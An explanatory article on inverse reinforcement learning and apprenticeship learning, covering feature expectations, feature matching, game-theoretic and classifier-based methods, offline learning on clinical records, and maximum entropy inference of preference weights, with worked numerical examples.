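# Learning what an agent aims at from the average features of its choices

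## Options, features and the average of what was chosen

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is after from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that stands for how good a situation or an option is for the agent, and a learning program looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The problem is called inverse because the observer starts with the behaviour and tries to work out the reward.

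In much of the work on this problem, the observer describes each option by a list of measured features, averages the lists for the options the agent chose, and treats that average as a profile of the agent.

### Single choices

A feature is a measured property of an option or a situation, written as a number. For example, a dish's features might include its spiciness and price, and a driving situation's might include the car's lane and its distance to the next car. The feature vector of an option $x$, written $\phi(x)$, lists the option's feature values in a fixed order. The observer picks the features, and some tasks need many. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) cites a project in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights.

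The menu is the set of options available to the agent at one choice. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each action.

To get from features to what the agent wants, the observer needs an assumption, and the usual one is that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

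The numbers $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the preference weights. More of a feature makes an option better for the agent if the feature's weight is positive and worse if it is negative. The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the agent would trade one feature for the other. Suppose a diner has a weight of 2 on spiciness and −0.5 on price. A dish with spiciness 4 and price 12 has a reward of 8 − 6 = 2, and a dish with spiciness 1 and price 6 has a reward of 2 − 3 = −1. A diner who maximises reward orders the spicier dish. The observer sees the menu and the order but not the weights.

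For single choices the profile is just the mean feature vector of the chosen options. If the agent picked $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $n$ menus, the profile is

$$\bar{\phi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the weights to the agent's average features gives its average reward, $w \cdot \bar{\phi}$. So an observer who doesn't know the weights can still tell that two agents with the same average features did equally well, whichever weights are used to judge them both, as long as the list of features includes everything that matters to the agents.

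In an example with one feature, a diner goes to a restaurant four times and each time chooses between two dishes that differ only in how spicy they are.

| Visit | Spiciness of the two dishes | Spiciness of the dish chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 and 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 5 | 5 |

The four choices add up to 20, so the diner's profile is 5.

The arithmetic is correct, but we still need to settle what we can infer about the diner from the average of 5, if anything. A diner who wants as much heat as possible would order the same four dishes as one who wants a spiciness near 5. The average also leaves out the four dishes that the diner turned down.

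### Choices that lead to other choices

The diner's first order did not affect the second menu, but in driving, flying or playing a game, earlier choices affect later options. A driver who moves into the left lane now will meet different gaps in the traffic ten seconds later. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and the probabilities of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run through the process.

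In a trajectory every step has its own features, and the observer has to add them up somehow. The usual way is to discount later steps, multiplying the features at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a feature ten steps ahead counts for about 35 percent of the same feature now. Discounting makes near things matter more than distant ones, and it also keeps the total finite when the trajectory has no end. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feature expectation of a policy $\pi$ as the expected discounted total:

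$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $E$ is the average over any randomness in the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy. The result is a vector with one entry for each feature. Arora and Doshi call this kind of quantity an "expected feature count" and note that reinforcement learning researchers also call it a successor feature.

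The link to reward also holds for sequences of choices. If the reward at each step is $w \cdot \phi(s_t)$, the weights factor out of the sum, and the policy's expected discounted reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good for the agent, even if they look quite different step by step.

Suppose the four dishes were courses of one meal, eaten in the order 4, 5, 6, 5, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted total is 4 + 4.5 + 4.86 + 3.645, or about 17.0, which is no longer on the scale of the individual dishes. Dividing by the sum of the discount factors (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439) restores that scale and gives 4.94. In the reverse order, the same courses would give 5.05. The difference is small here, but it means that a discounted profile depends on when the agent took things as well as what it took. For endless trajectories, the equivalent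 correction is to multiply by $1 - \gamma$, as Abbeel and Ng do when they plot their results.

The feature expectation depends on the environment as well as the policy, because the environment determines the starting states and the consequences of each action. The diner's case fits the same definition, with each menu as a starting state and only one step. The expectation is then an average over whatever menus the diner happens to meet.

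An observer usually has only a few recorded trajectories, not $\mu(\pi)$ itself, so the profile is the average of those trajectories' discounted feature totals.

Abbeel and Ng give real profiles for a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed speed faster than the other traffic, and the simulator recorded 1,200 samples per style. The 15 features covered the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. The table shows the most informative ones. It leaves out driving off the road on the left, which never happened in the demonstrations.

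| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
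| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

Each entry is a share of the 1,200 samples. The "nice" driver, for example, was in the right lane for 718 of them. The profiles make the styles easy to tell apart, and most of them match the instructions the driver was following. But the drivers in the last two rows both spent 6 percent of the time in collision, one because he was trying to hit cars and the other because he paid them no attention. Only the other features, or knowledge of the traffic, could show which driver wanted crashes and which was indifferent to them.

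Even so, a profile can be useful just as a description. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013) represents each observed agent by a vector of its averaged discounted features, and uses these vectors to sort decision-makers into categories. We can call this average the agent's behavioural feature expectation without yet claiming anything about its motives.

### Where the idea comes from

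Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the inverse problem. According to Arora and Doshi, one application he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write the reward down. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally posed the problem for Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms, two for when the observer knows the agent's whole policy and one for the more realistic case where the observer has only some trajectories.

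Ng and Russell also found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, a problem the field still faces. One such reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. They used heuristics to choose a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones.

Abbeel and Ng came to the problem from engineering. They could drive competently, they wrote, and yet did not believe that they could specify a reward for driving well. Such a reward would need exact weights for following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane changes and much else, and in practice engineers adjusted the numbers by hand until the machine behaved. Showing someone how to drive is far easier. Their proposal was to take the demonstrator's feature expectation as the thing to learn from, and to give up the guarantee of finding the true reward. This made the average of the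 features the central quantity of what they called apprenticeship learning, which means learning a task by watching an expert do it. (The word "expert" has stuck for any observed agent, including the one who crashes into everybody.)

### What people do with a profile

An engineer who wants a machine to drive like a particular person can treat the profile as behaviour to reproduce. The task is then feature matching, a search for a policy whose feature expectation equals the observed one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents apprenticeship learning this way, since matching the expert's feature expectations within a small tolerance is enough and recovering the true weights is unnecessary. Similarly, a robot that orders for the diner only has to average 5 on the same menus, and nobody has to decide what the diner's 5 means.

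*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several policies can have the same expected feature counts, so matching those counts doesn't guarantee matching behavior. Suppose one driver spends a minute in the left lane and then a minute in the right, while another swaps lanes every ten seconds over the same two minutes. Both spend half their time in each lane, so the observer can't tell them apart by their average features unless those features include lane changes.

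Sometimes the observer wants to predict an agent's behavior rather than copy it. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes a robot that watches other robots on patrol and has to slip past them to a goal. It needs to know the patrollers' preferences to predict where they will go. In work of this kind, the profile is evidence about preference weights. The observer guesses the weights, computes the best policy under that guess, and compares that policy's feature expectation with the observed profile. The difference shows which way to adjust the weights.

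If we guess that the diner puts a weight of −1 on spiciness, the best policy is to order the mildest dish from each of the four menus. Those dishes have spiciness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The diner's observed average is 5, so the guess is much too low and the weight has to rise.

With more features, the fitted weights can show differences that one entry of the profile hides. The two drivers each spent 6 percent of the time in collision, but Abbeel and Ng's program gave collision a weight of about 0.11 for the one who tried to hit cars and 0.01 for the one who ignored them. That is encouraging, though Abbeel and Ng say their theory guarantees nothing about any set of weights the method finds.

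We can also treat the profile as a target, a point in feature space that the agent tries to get close to, so that too little or too much of a feature is worse. Older work on robots used a similar approach. Abbeel and Ng describe a 1997 experiment by Atkeson and Schaal in which a robot arm followed a demonstrated movement, under a reward that fell with the square of the distance from the demonstrated path. The target there was a whole trajectory that a person had deliberately chosen. Abbeel and Ng add that the approach would fail on a motorway, where blindly repeating the expert's path doesn't help because the traffic is different every time.

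Treating the diner's 5 as a target assumes more than either of these, since nobody demonstrated a dish of spiciness 5 as the one to aim for. The 5 is an average that depends on what the kitchen had that week. If it is a target, then a 5 is the best dish the restaurant could serve and a 9 is as bad as a 1. But the observer has only seen the diner refuse a 1, and has never seen a 9 on the menu.

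## Estimating the average and finding behaviour that matches it

A driver's profile summarises the trips on record, but the observer usually wants the driver's feature expectation $\mu_E$ (the E stands for "expert"), an average over all the trips the driver might have made.

### How much watching is enough

The usual estimate of $\mu_E$ is the profile itself, which is a sample mean. For $m$ recorded trajectories, where $s_t^{(i)}$ is the state at step $t$ of the $i$-th one, Abbeel and Ng write it as

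$$\hat{\mu}_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi\left(s_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Recorded trajectories are finite, so the inner sum stops after some number of steps $H$. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the omitted terms add up to at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ per feature. This bound falls to a chosen error $\epsilon$ when $H$ reaches $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$. An error of 0.1 requires 44 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and 688 with a discount factor of 0.99.

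The scale of the features matters because everything that follows measures the distance between two profiles, which depends on the units. With prices in pence, a trivial difference in price would swamp any difference in spiciness. Abbeel and Ng therefore put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1. Weights that exceed this limit can be scaled down to meet it. For example, if the diner has a weight of 2 on spiciness, which runs up to 10, and −0.5 on price, which runs up to 20, the weights on the new scale are 20 and −10. Dividing both by 30 gives 2/3 and −1/3. The diner still orders the same dishes, since multiplying all the weights by one positive number doesn't change which dish is best.

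How many trajectories does the observer need? Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number is enough:

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $\epsilon$ is the shortfall in total reward that we are willing to accept, and $\delta$ is the probability that the shortfall is larger than $\epsilon$. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample mean is far from the true mean. The $2k$ inside the logarithm comes from applying the inequality to each feature and adding up the $k$ probabilities of failure. The $k$ in front comes from combining the $k$ separate errors into one distance.

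With 15 features, as in the driving simulator, and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 3,000 × log 600, or 19,191 trajectories. An error of 1 is not a demanding standard, since the total discounted reward can range from −10 to 10. In the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng used one trajectory per style.

The gap is so large because the bound has to hold for every environment and every set of weights. The formula is more useful for showing what doesn't affect the number of demonstrations needed than for calculating that number. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the number depends on how many features there are, not on the size of the state space or the complexity of the expert's policy. An observer with a short list of features can therefore learn from few demonstrations even in a huge environment.

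Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had one feature, which recorded whether the agent was in it. Most regions carried no reward, and 30 percent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With only a few recorded trajectories, their method came close to the expert's performance. A program that repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had a record, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. Two other programs copied the expert's habits region by region and never reached the expert's level, because the right move varies within a region. Abbeel and Ng's method needed even fewer trajectories when they specified which regions carried a reward.

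### Why a match is enough

Suppose we have found a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectation lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Then for any weights $w$ whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| = |w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)| \leq \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \leq \epsilon$$

The left-hand side is the difference in total reward between the two policies, because reward is linear in the features. The first inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (Cauchy–Schwarz), and the second because the length of $w$ is at most 1. We never needed to know the true weights, so the learner does nearly as well as the expert whatever the expert wanted. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) gives the same argument for features that describe an action as well as a state.

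Conversely, if two policies have different feature expectations, weights that point along the difference make one policy better than the other. So a learner who knows nothing about the weights can be sure of equalling the expert only by matching the expert's feature expectations.

The proof assumes that the features capture everything in the true reward. If they miss something, the learner can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest missing piece.

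### Finding the policy

The proof doesn't tell us how to find $\pi$. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, starts with what he calls the hard way, which is to list every policy and compare each one's feature expectation with the expert's. The grid above has 16,384 cells and four actions, so it has $4^{16384}$ deterministic policies, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gets by with a short list and adds one policy at a time. It needs a model of the environment and a planner, meaning a reinforcement learning program that finds the best policy for any reward we give it. The maximum-margin version goes like this:

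1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is no larger than $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the planner with those weights as the reward.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectation, put it on the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse step, since it looks for a reward that would explain why the expert acted differently from all the policies so far. It is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group has a single member, the expert's profile. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts. The planner then searches for a policy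 that the classifier would misclassify as the expert. This reading explains why the weights need not be anything the expert cares about.

When the algorithm stops, it leaves a list of policies. No single policy may match the expert, but a mixture of them does. To run a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectation is the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities, so the learner chooses the probabilities that bring this average closest to $\mu_E$. A mixture never needs more than $k + 1$ policies. Alternatively, the designer can look through the list and pick a policy that behaves acceptably.

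The projection version does without the classifier. It keeps a single point $\bar{\mu}$, the feature expectation of the best mixture so far, and uses the remaining gap as the weights: $w = \mu_E - \bar{\mu}$. The planner finds the best policy for those weights, with feature expectation $\mu$, and the algorithm moves $\bar{\mu}$ to the point nearest the expert's profile on the line through $\bar{\mu}$ and $\mu$:

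$$\bar{\mu}_{\text{new}} = \bar{\mu} + \frac{(\mu-\bar{\mu})\cdot(\mu_E-\bar{\mu})}{(\mu-\bar{\mu})\cdot(\mu-\bar{\mu})}\,(\mu-\bar{\mu})$$

The algorithm stops when the gap is shorter than $\epsilon$. Until then, every round shrinks the gap by at least a fixed factor, so both versions finish in $O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$ rounds. On the grid, they converged at about the same speed, with projection slightly faster.

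That count assumes a perfect planner. Ambainis and Lim allow an imperfect one, but their bound holds only if the planner's error is below $\epsilon^2$. A learner who wants to come within 0.1 of the expert therefore needs a planner that comes within 0.01 of the best policy. They also give a quantum version whose running time per round grows with the square root of the number of features and of the number of actions, but depends much more steeply on accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with a nearly perfect planner, the terms for accuracy and discounting make the quantum bound about $10^{26}$ times the ordinary one, so the saving on features is only of theoretical interest.

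### A match that reveals no preference

Suppose a courier can take one of two roads, and we score each trip for speed and smoothness. Always taking the fast road gives an average of (1, 0), and always taking the smooth road gives (0, 1). The courier's observed average is (0.6, 0.4).

Start the projection version with the fast road. The gap is (0.6, 0.4) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.4), and this becomes the first set of weights. Under these weights speed is bad and smoothness is good, so the planner chooses the smooth road, with an average of (0, 1). Next we project. The step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (−1, 1), and the fraction in the formula is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The new point is

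$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(-1, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)$$

This is exactly the courier's profile. The mixture takes the fast road with probability 0.6 and the smooth road with probability 0.4. The remaining gap is (0, 0), so the final weight vector is also (0, 0).

The imitation succeeds completely, because the learner's average reward equals the courier's for every possible pair of weights on speed and smoothness. But the weights in this algorithm measure the remaining difference between the courier's profile and the learner's, so here they are zero. A reward with zero weights makes all roads equally good, so we have learned nothing about what the courier likes.

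The earlier weights are no better as evidence. The first pair, (−0.4, 0.4), describes somebody who dislikes speed, although the courier took the fast road more often than not. If we had started with the smooth road, the first pair would have been (0.6, −0.6), which means the opposite. The maximum-margin version ends with the same result, because once both roads are on the list, no weights give the courier a higher score than both roads.

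Can we infer anything from the 60/40 split? A courier who maximised a weighted sum of speed and smoothness, with unequal weights, would take the same road every day. So either the two count equally, or the courier makes mistakes, or the choice depends on something we didn't measure, such as whether the parcels were fragile. (Maximum entropy methods do get unequal weights out of such a split, by assuming that choices are noisy.)

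### The five driving styles

In the motorway simulator, the car had five actions: steer into one of the three lanes, or drive off the road on the left or right. Its speed was fixed, so leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. For each of the five demonstrated styles, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked one policy from the list by inspection. Each cell of the table gives the demonstrator's share of the time first and the learned policy's second.

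| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
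| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Each learned policy drives in recognisably the same style as its demonstrator. The worst match is the nasty driver, whose learned policy spent 32 percent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47 percent, and hit cars more often. Such mismatches are expected from a single policy, because the guarantee of a close match applies to the mixture of policies.

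The drivers demonstrated styles without writing down a reward, so Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the learned policies against. Their evidence is the match in the table and their own judgement that each policy drove in the right style. For the nice driver, the weights were negative for collisions and for leaving the road, and highest for the right lane, as the instructions would suggest. The courier example shows why sensible weights like these are welcome but can't be relied on.

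### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that matching guarantees the learner will do neither much worse nor much better than the expert, so a learner who matches a bad driver also drives badly. Their remedy relies on designers often knowing whether a feature is good or bad. They define every feature so that more of it is better, and assume that the true weights are zero or positive and add up to 1.

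They then set up a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly a mixture $\psi$, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\min_{w}\left[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\right]$$

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

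With only two roads, the courier's game has a value of zero, and the learner's best choice is the same 60/40 mixture. If a third road opens with an average of (0.8, 0.6), it beats the courier's (0.6, 0.4) by 0.2 on both features. It is therefore better by 0.2 whatever the weights, and the value of the game rises to 0.2. A learner that only matches features would not take the new road, because the old mixture already matches the courier's average exactly.

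All of the gain comes from knowing the signs. If the courier might dislike smoothness, the third road could be worse than the courier's habit. Syed and Schapire show that a designer who is unsure about a feature can enter it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. If the designer does this for every feature, the value of the game drops to zero and the learner goes back to imitating the courier.

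They solve the game with a multiplicative weights algorithm, which starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then lowers a feature's weight more the further the learner is ahead of the expert on it, which shifts the emphasis to features where the learner lags. After $T$ rounds, the answer is an equal mixture of all $T$ policies. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$ instead of $k\log k$. Their bound on the number of demonstrations also drops the leading factor of $k$, although they believe the same improvement applies to the projection method. With the numbers used earlier and no other sources of error, the bound is 11,515 trajectories.

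They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, staying clear of other cars and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game version | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Bad" demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
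| Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game version with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both demonstrators' driving, including their crashes. The game version matched the fast driver's speed with half the collisions, and it produced safe driving from the bad driver's demonstrations.

But the bad driver was trying to hit cars and leave the road. By that driver's standards the game version failed completely, and its guarantee doesn't apply because the driver's true weights had the opposite sign from the one it assumes. The last row of the table also shows this failure, since the learner got the same results after watching the bad driver as it did with no demonstrator. This is the right outcome for an engineer who wants a safe car, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what the driver was aiming at, because the method replaced the evidence with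 the designer's view of good driving.

### Putting the average inside a classifier

The methods so far call the planner in every round, and each call takes a lot of computation when the problem is large. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, present a method called SCIRL that never calls the planner. It starts from a feature expectation defined for each state $s$ and action $a$. Let $\mu_E(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of features if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves like the expert. With reward weights $\theta$, the expected discounted reward is then $\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a)$.

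SCIRL treats this number as the score of an action and trains a classifier to give the expert's action the highest score in each recorded state. The weights it learns serve as the reward. The only hard part is estimating $\mu_E(s,a)$, which means evaluating one policy that the observer has already watched, whereas the planner has to find a new optimal policy each time.

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is close to optimal for the resulting reward if the classifier makes few errors and the estimates of $\mu_E(s,a)$ are good, but the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a classifier that is wrong 1 percent of the time, it allows a loss of up to 18 percent of the largest possible total reward, even if the estimates are perfect and a constant that depends on the environment takes its most favourable value. They also argue that the method is very unlikely to return the reward that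 is zero everywhere, because zero weights make all actions tie. The classifier would then be guessing, and with five actions it would be wrong 80 percent of the time.

Recordings of an expert show what followed from the expert's actions but not what would have followed from others. When they had no other data, Klein and colleagues assumed that any other action merely delays the expert's future by one step, so that its features are $\gamma$ times those of the expert's action. Their theory doesn't cover this shortcut, which changes what the classifier learns. The classifier scores the expert's action highest whenever the expert's future has a positive total reward, so the fitted weights are a weighted sum of the feature totals from the recorded futures, with no negative coefficients. If each feature marks one kind of situation, no situation can get a negative weight, and any that the expert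 never met gets zero, whether the expert was avoiding it or never had the opportunity to reach it.

Even so, the shortcut worked well on a simulated motorway. The researchers wrote the expert's reward by hand, so they could score every method against it. After about a hundred recorded steps, SCIRL matched the projection method, which had a full model of the environment, and both came close to the expert. With 400 steps, SCIRL ran about a hundred times faster than the projection method. A plain classifier that mapped states directly to actions did worse with 400 steps than SCIRL did with about ten.

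### Learning from records alone

In a hospital, nobody can try out a half-trained treatment policy to see what its average features would be. Batch, or offline, learning means learning from a fixed set of records, with no simulator and no new trials. Feature matching is difficult in this setting because the algorithm has to compute the average features of every policy it considers, but the records come only from the expert's policy.

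*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) trains a neural network to make the estimate. The feature expectation of an action equals the features seen now plus $\gamma$ times the feature expectation of whatever the policy does next. The current features and the next state come from the records, and the network estimates the feature expectation of the next action under the policy being considered. This works only if the policy stays close to what the expert did, since otherwise the network has to extrapolate to actions that nobody took. The search therefore starts from an ordinary imitator, trained to predict both the expert's action and the next state.

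They applied the method to records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each state had 46 measurements, and the action was one of five dose ranges of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. On patients held back for testing, the learned policy chose the same dose range as the clinicians 79 percent of the time. SCIRL matched the clinicians 36 percent of the time and an older method based on linear estimates 39 percent, even though both started from the same imitator and features.

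However, the imitator alone scored 80 percent. Estimating feature expectations and fitting a reward did not improve the match, and without the imitator the method did not converge on this task. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) had already asked when it is worth estimating a reward at all, given that the learner must still solve a decision process to get a policy from it. For Lee and colleagues, the goal is the reward itself, because it might explain what the clinicians were trying to do. Their learned reward favoured high doses for patients with low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or few platelets, and clinical experts found this sensible. This shows only that the reward is plausible, since another reward could produce the same doses and look just as sensible.

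More recently, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) allows rewards to differ between demonstrators and to change partway through a trajectory. On one educational and three clinical datasets, splitting trajectories into stretches with different rewards gave better results than any method Islam compared it with. He also found that adding poor demonstrations made the learned policy worse unless the program ranked them by quality.

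Islam also tested software that teaches probability in a real classroom. Its policy was learned from a small set of demonstrations. Students decided how to work on each problem, and the policy stepped in only when their choice differed from its own. These students scored higher on the final test than a group who got problem formats designed by experts but no adaptive guidance. After adjusting for earlier test scores, they also did better than students using a reinforcement learning policy trained on far more data, and the software overrode their decisions less than half as often. These results are good evidence that the policy works as a teaching tool, but test scores don't directly show whether the program inferred the right rewards from the demonstrations.

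## Turning the average into preference weights

A policy that matches the observed profile can stand in for the agent, but we can't infer the agent's preferences from it, because many policies produce the same average. Suppose a canteen serves the same three curries every day, with spiciness 1, 2 and 3, and a regular diner's orders average 2.5. The diner might order the 2 and the 3 equally often, or the 1 on a quarter of days and the 3 on the rest. Infinitely many other mixes also average 2.5. An observer who wants to predict tomorrow's order, or to say how much the diner likes spicy food, needs a rule for choosing among these mixes.

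### The least committed habit

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took their rule from statistics: among all the distributions with the observed average, choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution $P$ spreads its probability over the options:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

It is zero when one option is certain and largest when all the options are equally likely. Here are three habits that fit the diner:

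| Share of orders for the 1, the 2 and the 3 | Average spiciness | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

The first habit rules out the mildest curry and the second rules out the middle one, but an average of 2.5 is no evidence for either exclusion. The third favours hot dishes just enough to reach 2.5 and has the highest entropy of any habit with that average. Ziebart and colleagues argue that any other choice would build in a preference that the average doesn't imply. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another justification. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those with the right average, the maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

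To find this distribution, we maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: the average features must equal the profile $\bar\phi$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. With a multiplier for each constraint, the function to maximise is

$$-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x) + w\cdot\left(\sum_x P(x)\phi(x)-\bar\phi\right) + \lambda\left(\sum_x P(x)-1\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(x)$ to zero gives $-\ln P(x) - 1 + w\cdot\phi(x) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

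$$P(x) = \frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(x)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_y e^{w\cdot\phi(y)}$$

The multipliers $w$, introduced to enforce the match, also serve as preference weights. Options with equal reward $w\cdot\phi(x)$ are equally likely, and one more unit of reward multiplies an option's odds by $e$, about 2.72. For the curries, $w$ is 0.83, so each step up in spiciness multiplies the odds by 2.30.

We can reach the same weights without mentioning entropy. Take the exponential formula as a model of how the diner chooses, and look for the weights that make the recorded orders most probable. The log-likelihood per choice is

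$$\ell(w) = w\cdot\bar\phi - \ln Z(w)$$

The derivative of $\ln Z(w)$ is $\sum_x P(x)\phi(x)$, which is the average of the features under the model, so

$$\nabla\ell(w) = \bar\phi - E_w[\phi]$$

The gradient is the observed average minus the model's average. The observer therefore raises the weight of each feature whose average is higher for the agent than for the model, and lowers the weight of each feature whose average is lower. Because $\ell$ has no local peaks below its maximum, small enough steps in this direction lead to the best fit. The two averages are equal at the best fit, so the fitted model also solves the feature-matching problem.

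This method keeps its weights when the match is complete, whereas the projection method ended with weights of zero for the courier. For the courier's 60/40 split, the weight on speed exceeds the weight on smoothness by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This difference comes from assuming that the courier sometimes took the less rewarding road because their choices were noisy.

### An option taken 80 times in 100

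Suppose a person chooses 100 times between an option that has some feature and one that lacks it, and picks the option with the feature 80 times. The feature is 1 for that option and 0 for the other, so the profile is 0.8. The model's probability for the option with the feature is $e^w/(e^w+1)$.

With $w = 0$ the model's average is 0.5. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight has to rise. It stops rising when

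$$\frac{e^w}{e^w+1} = 0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^w = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The fitted model then takes the first option with probability 0.8, which gives back the average we started from. This agreement is no evidence for the model, since the fitting procedure guarantees it. With one feature and two options, any share between 0 and 1 has a weight that reproduces it exactly. (On a different menu the weight could stay at 1.39 while the average moved away from 0.8.)

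A hundred choices give only a rough estimate of the weight. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{100\times0.8\times0.2}$, or 0.25, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9.

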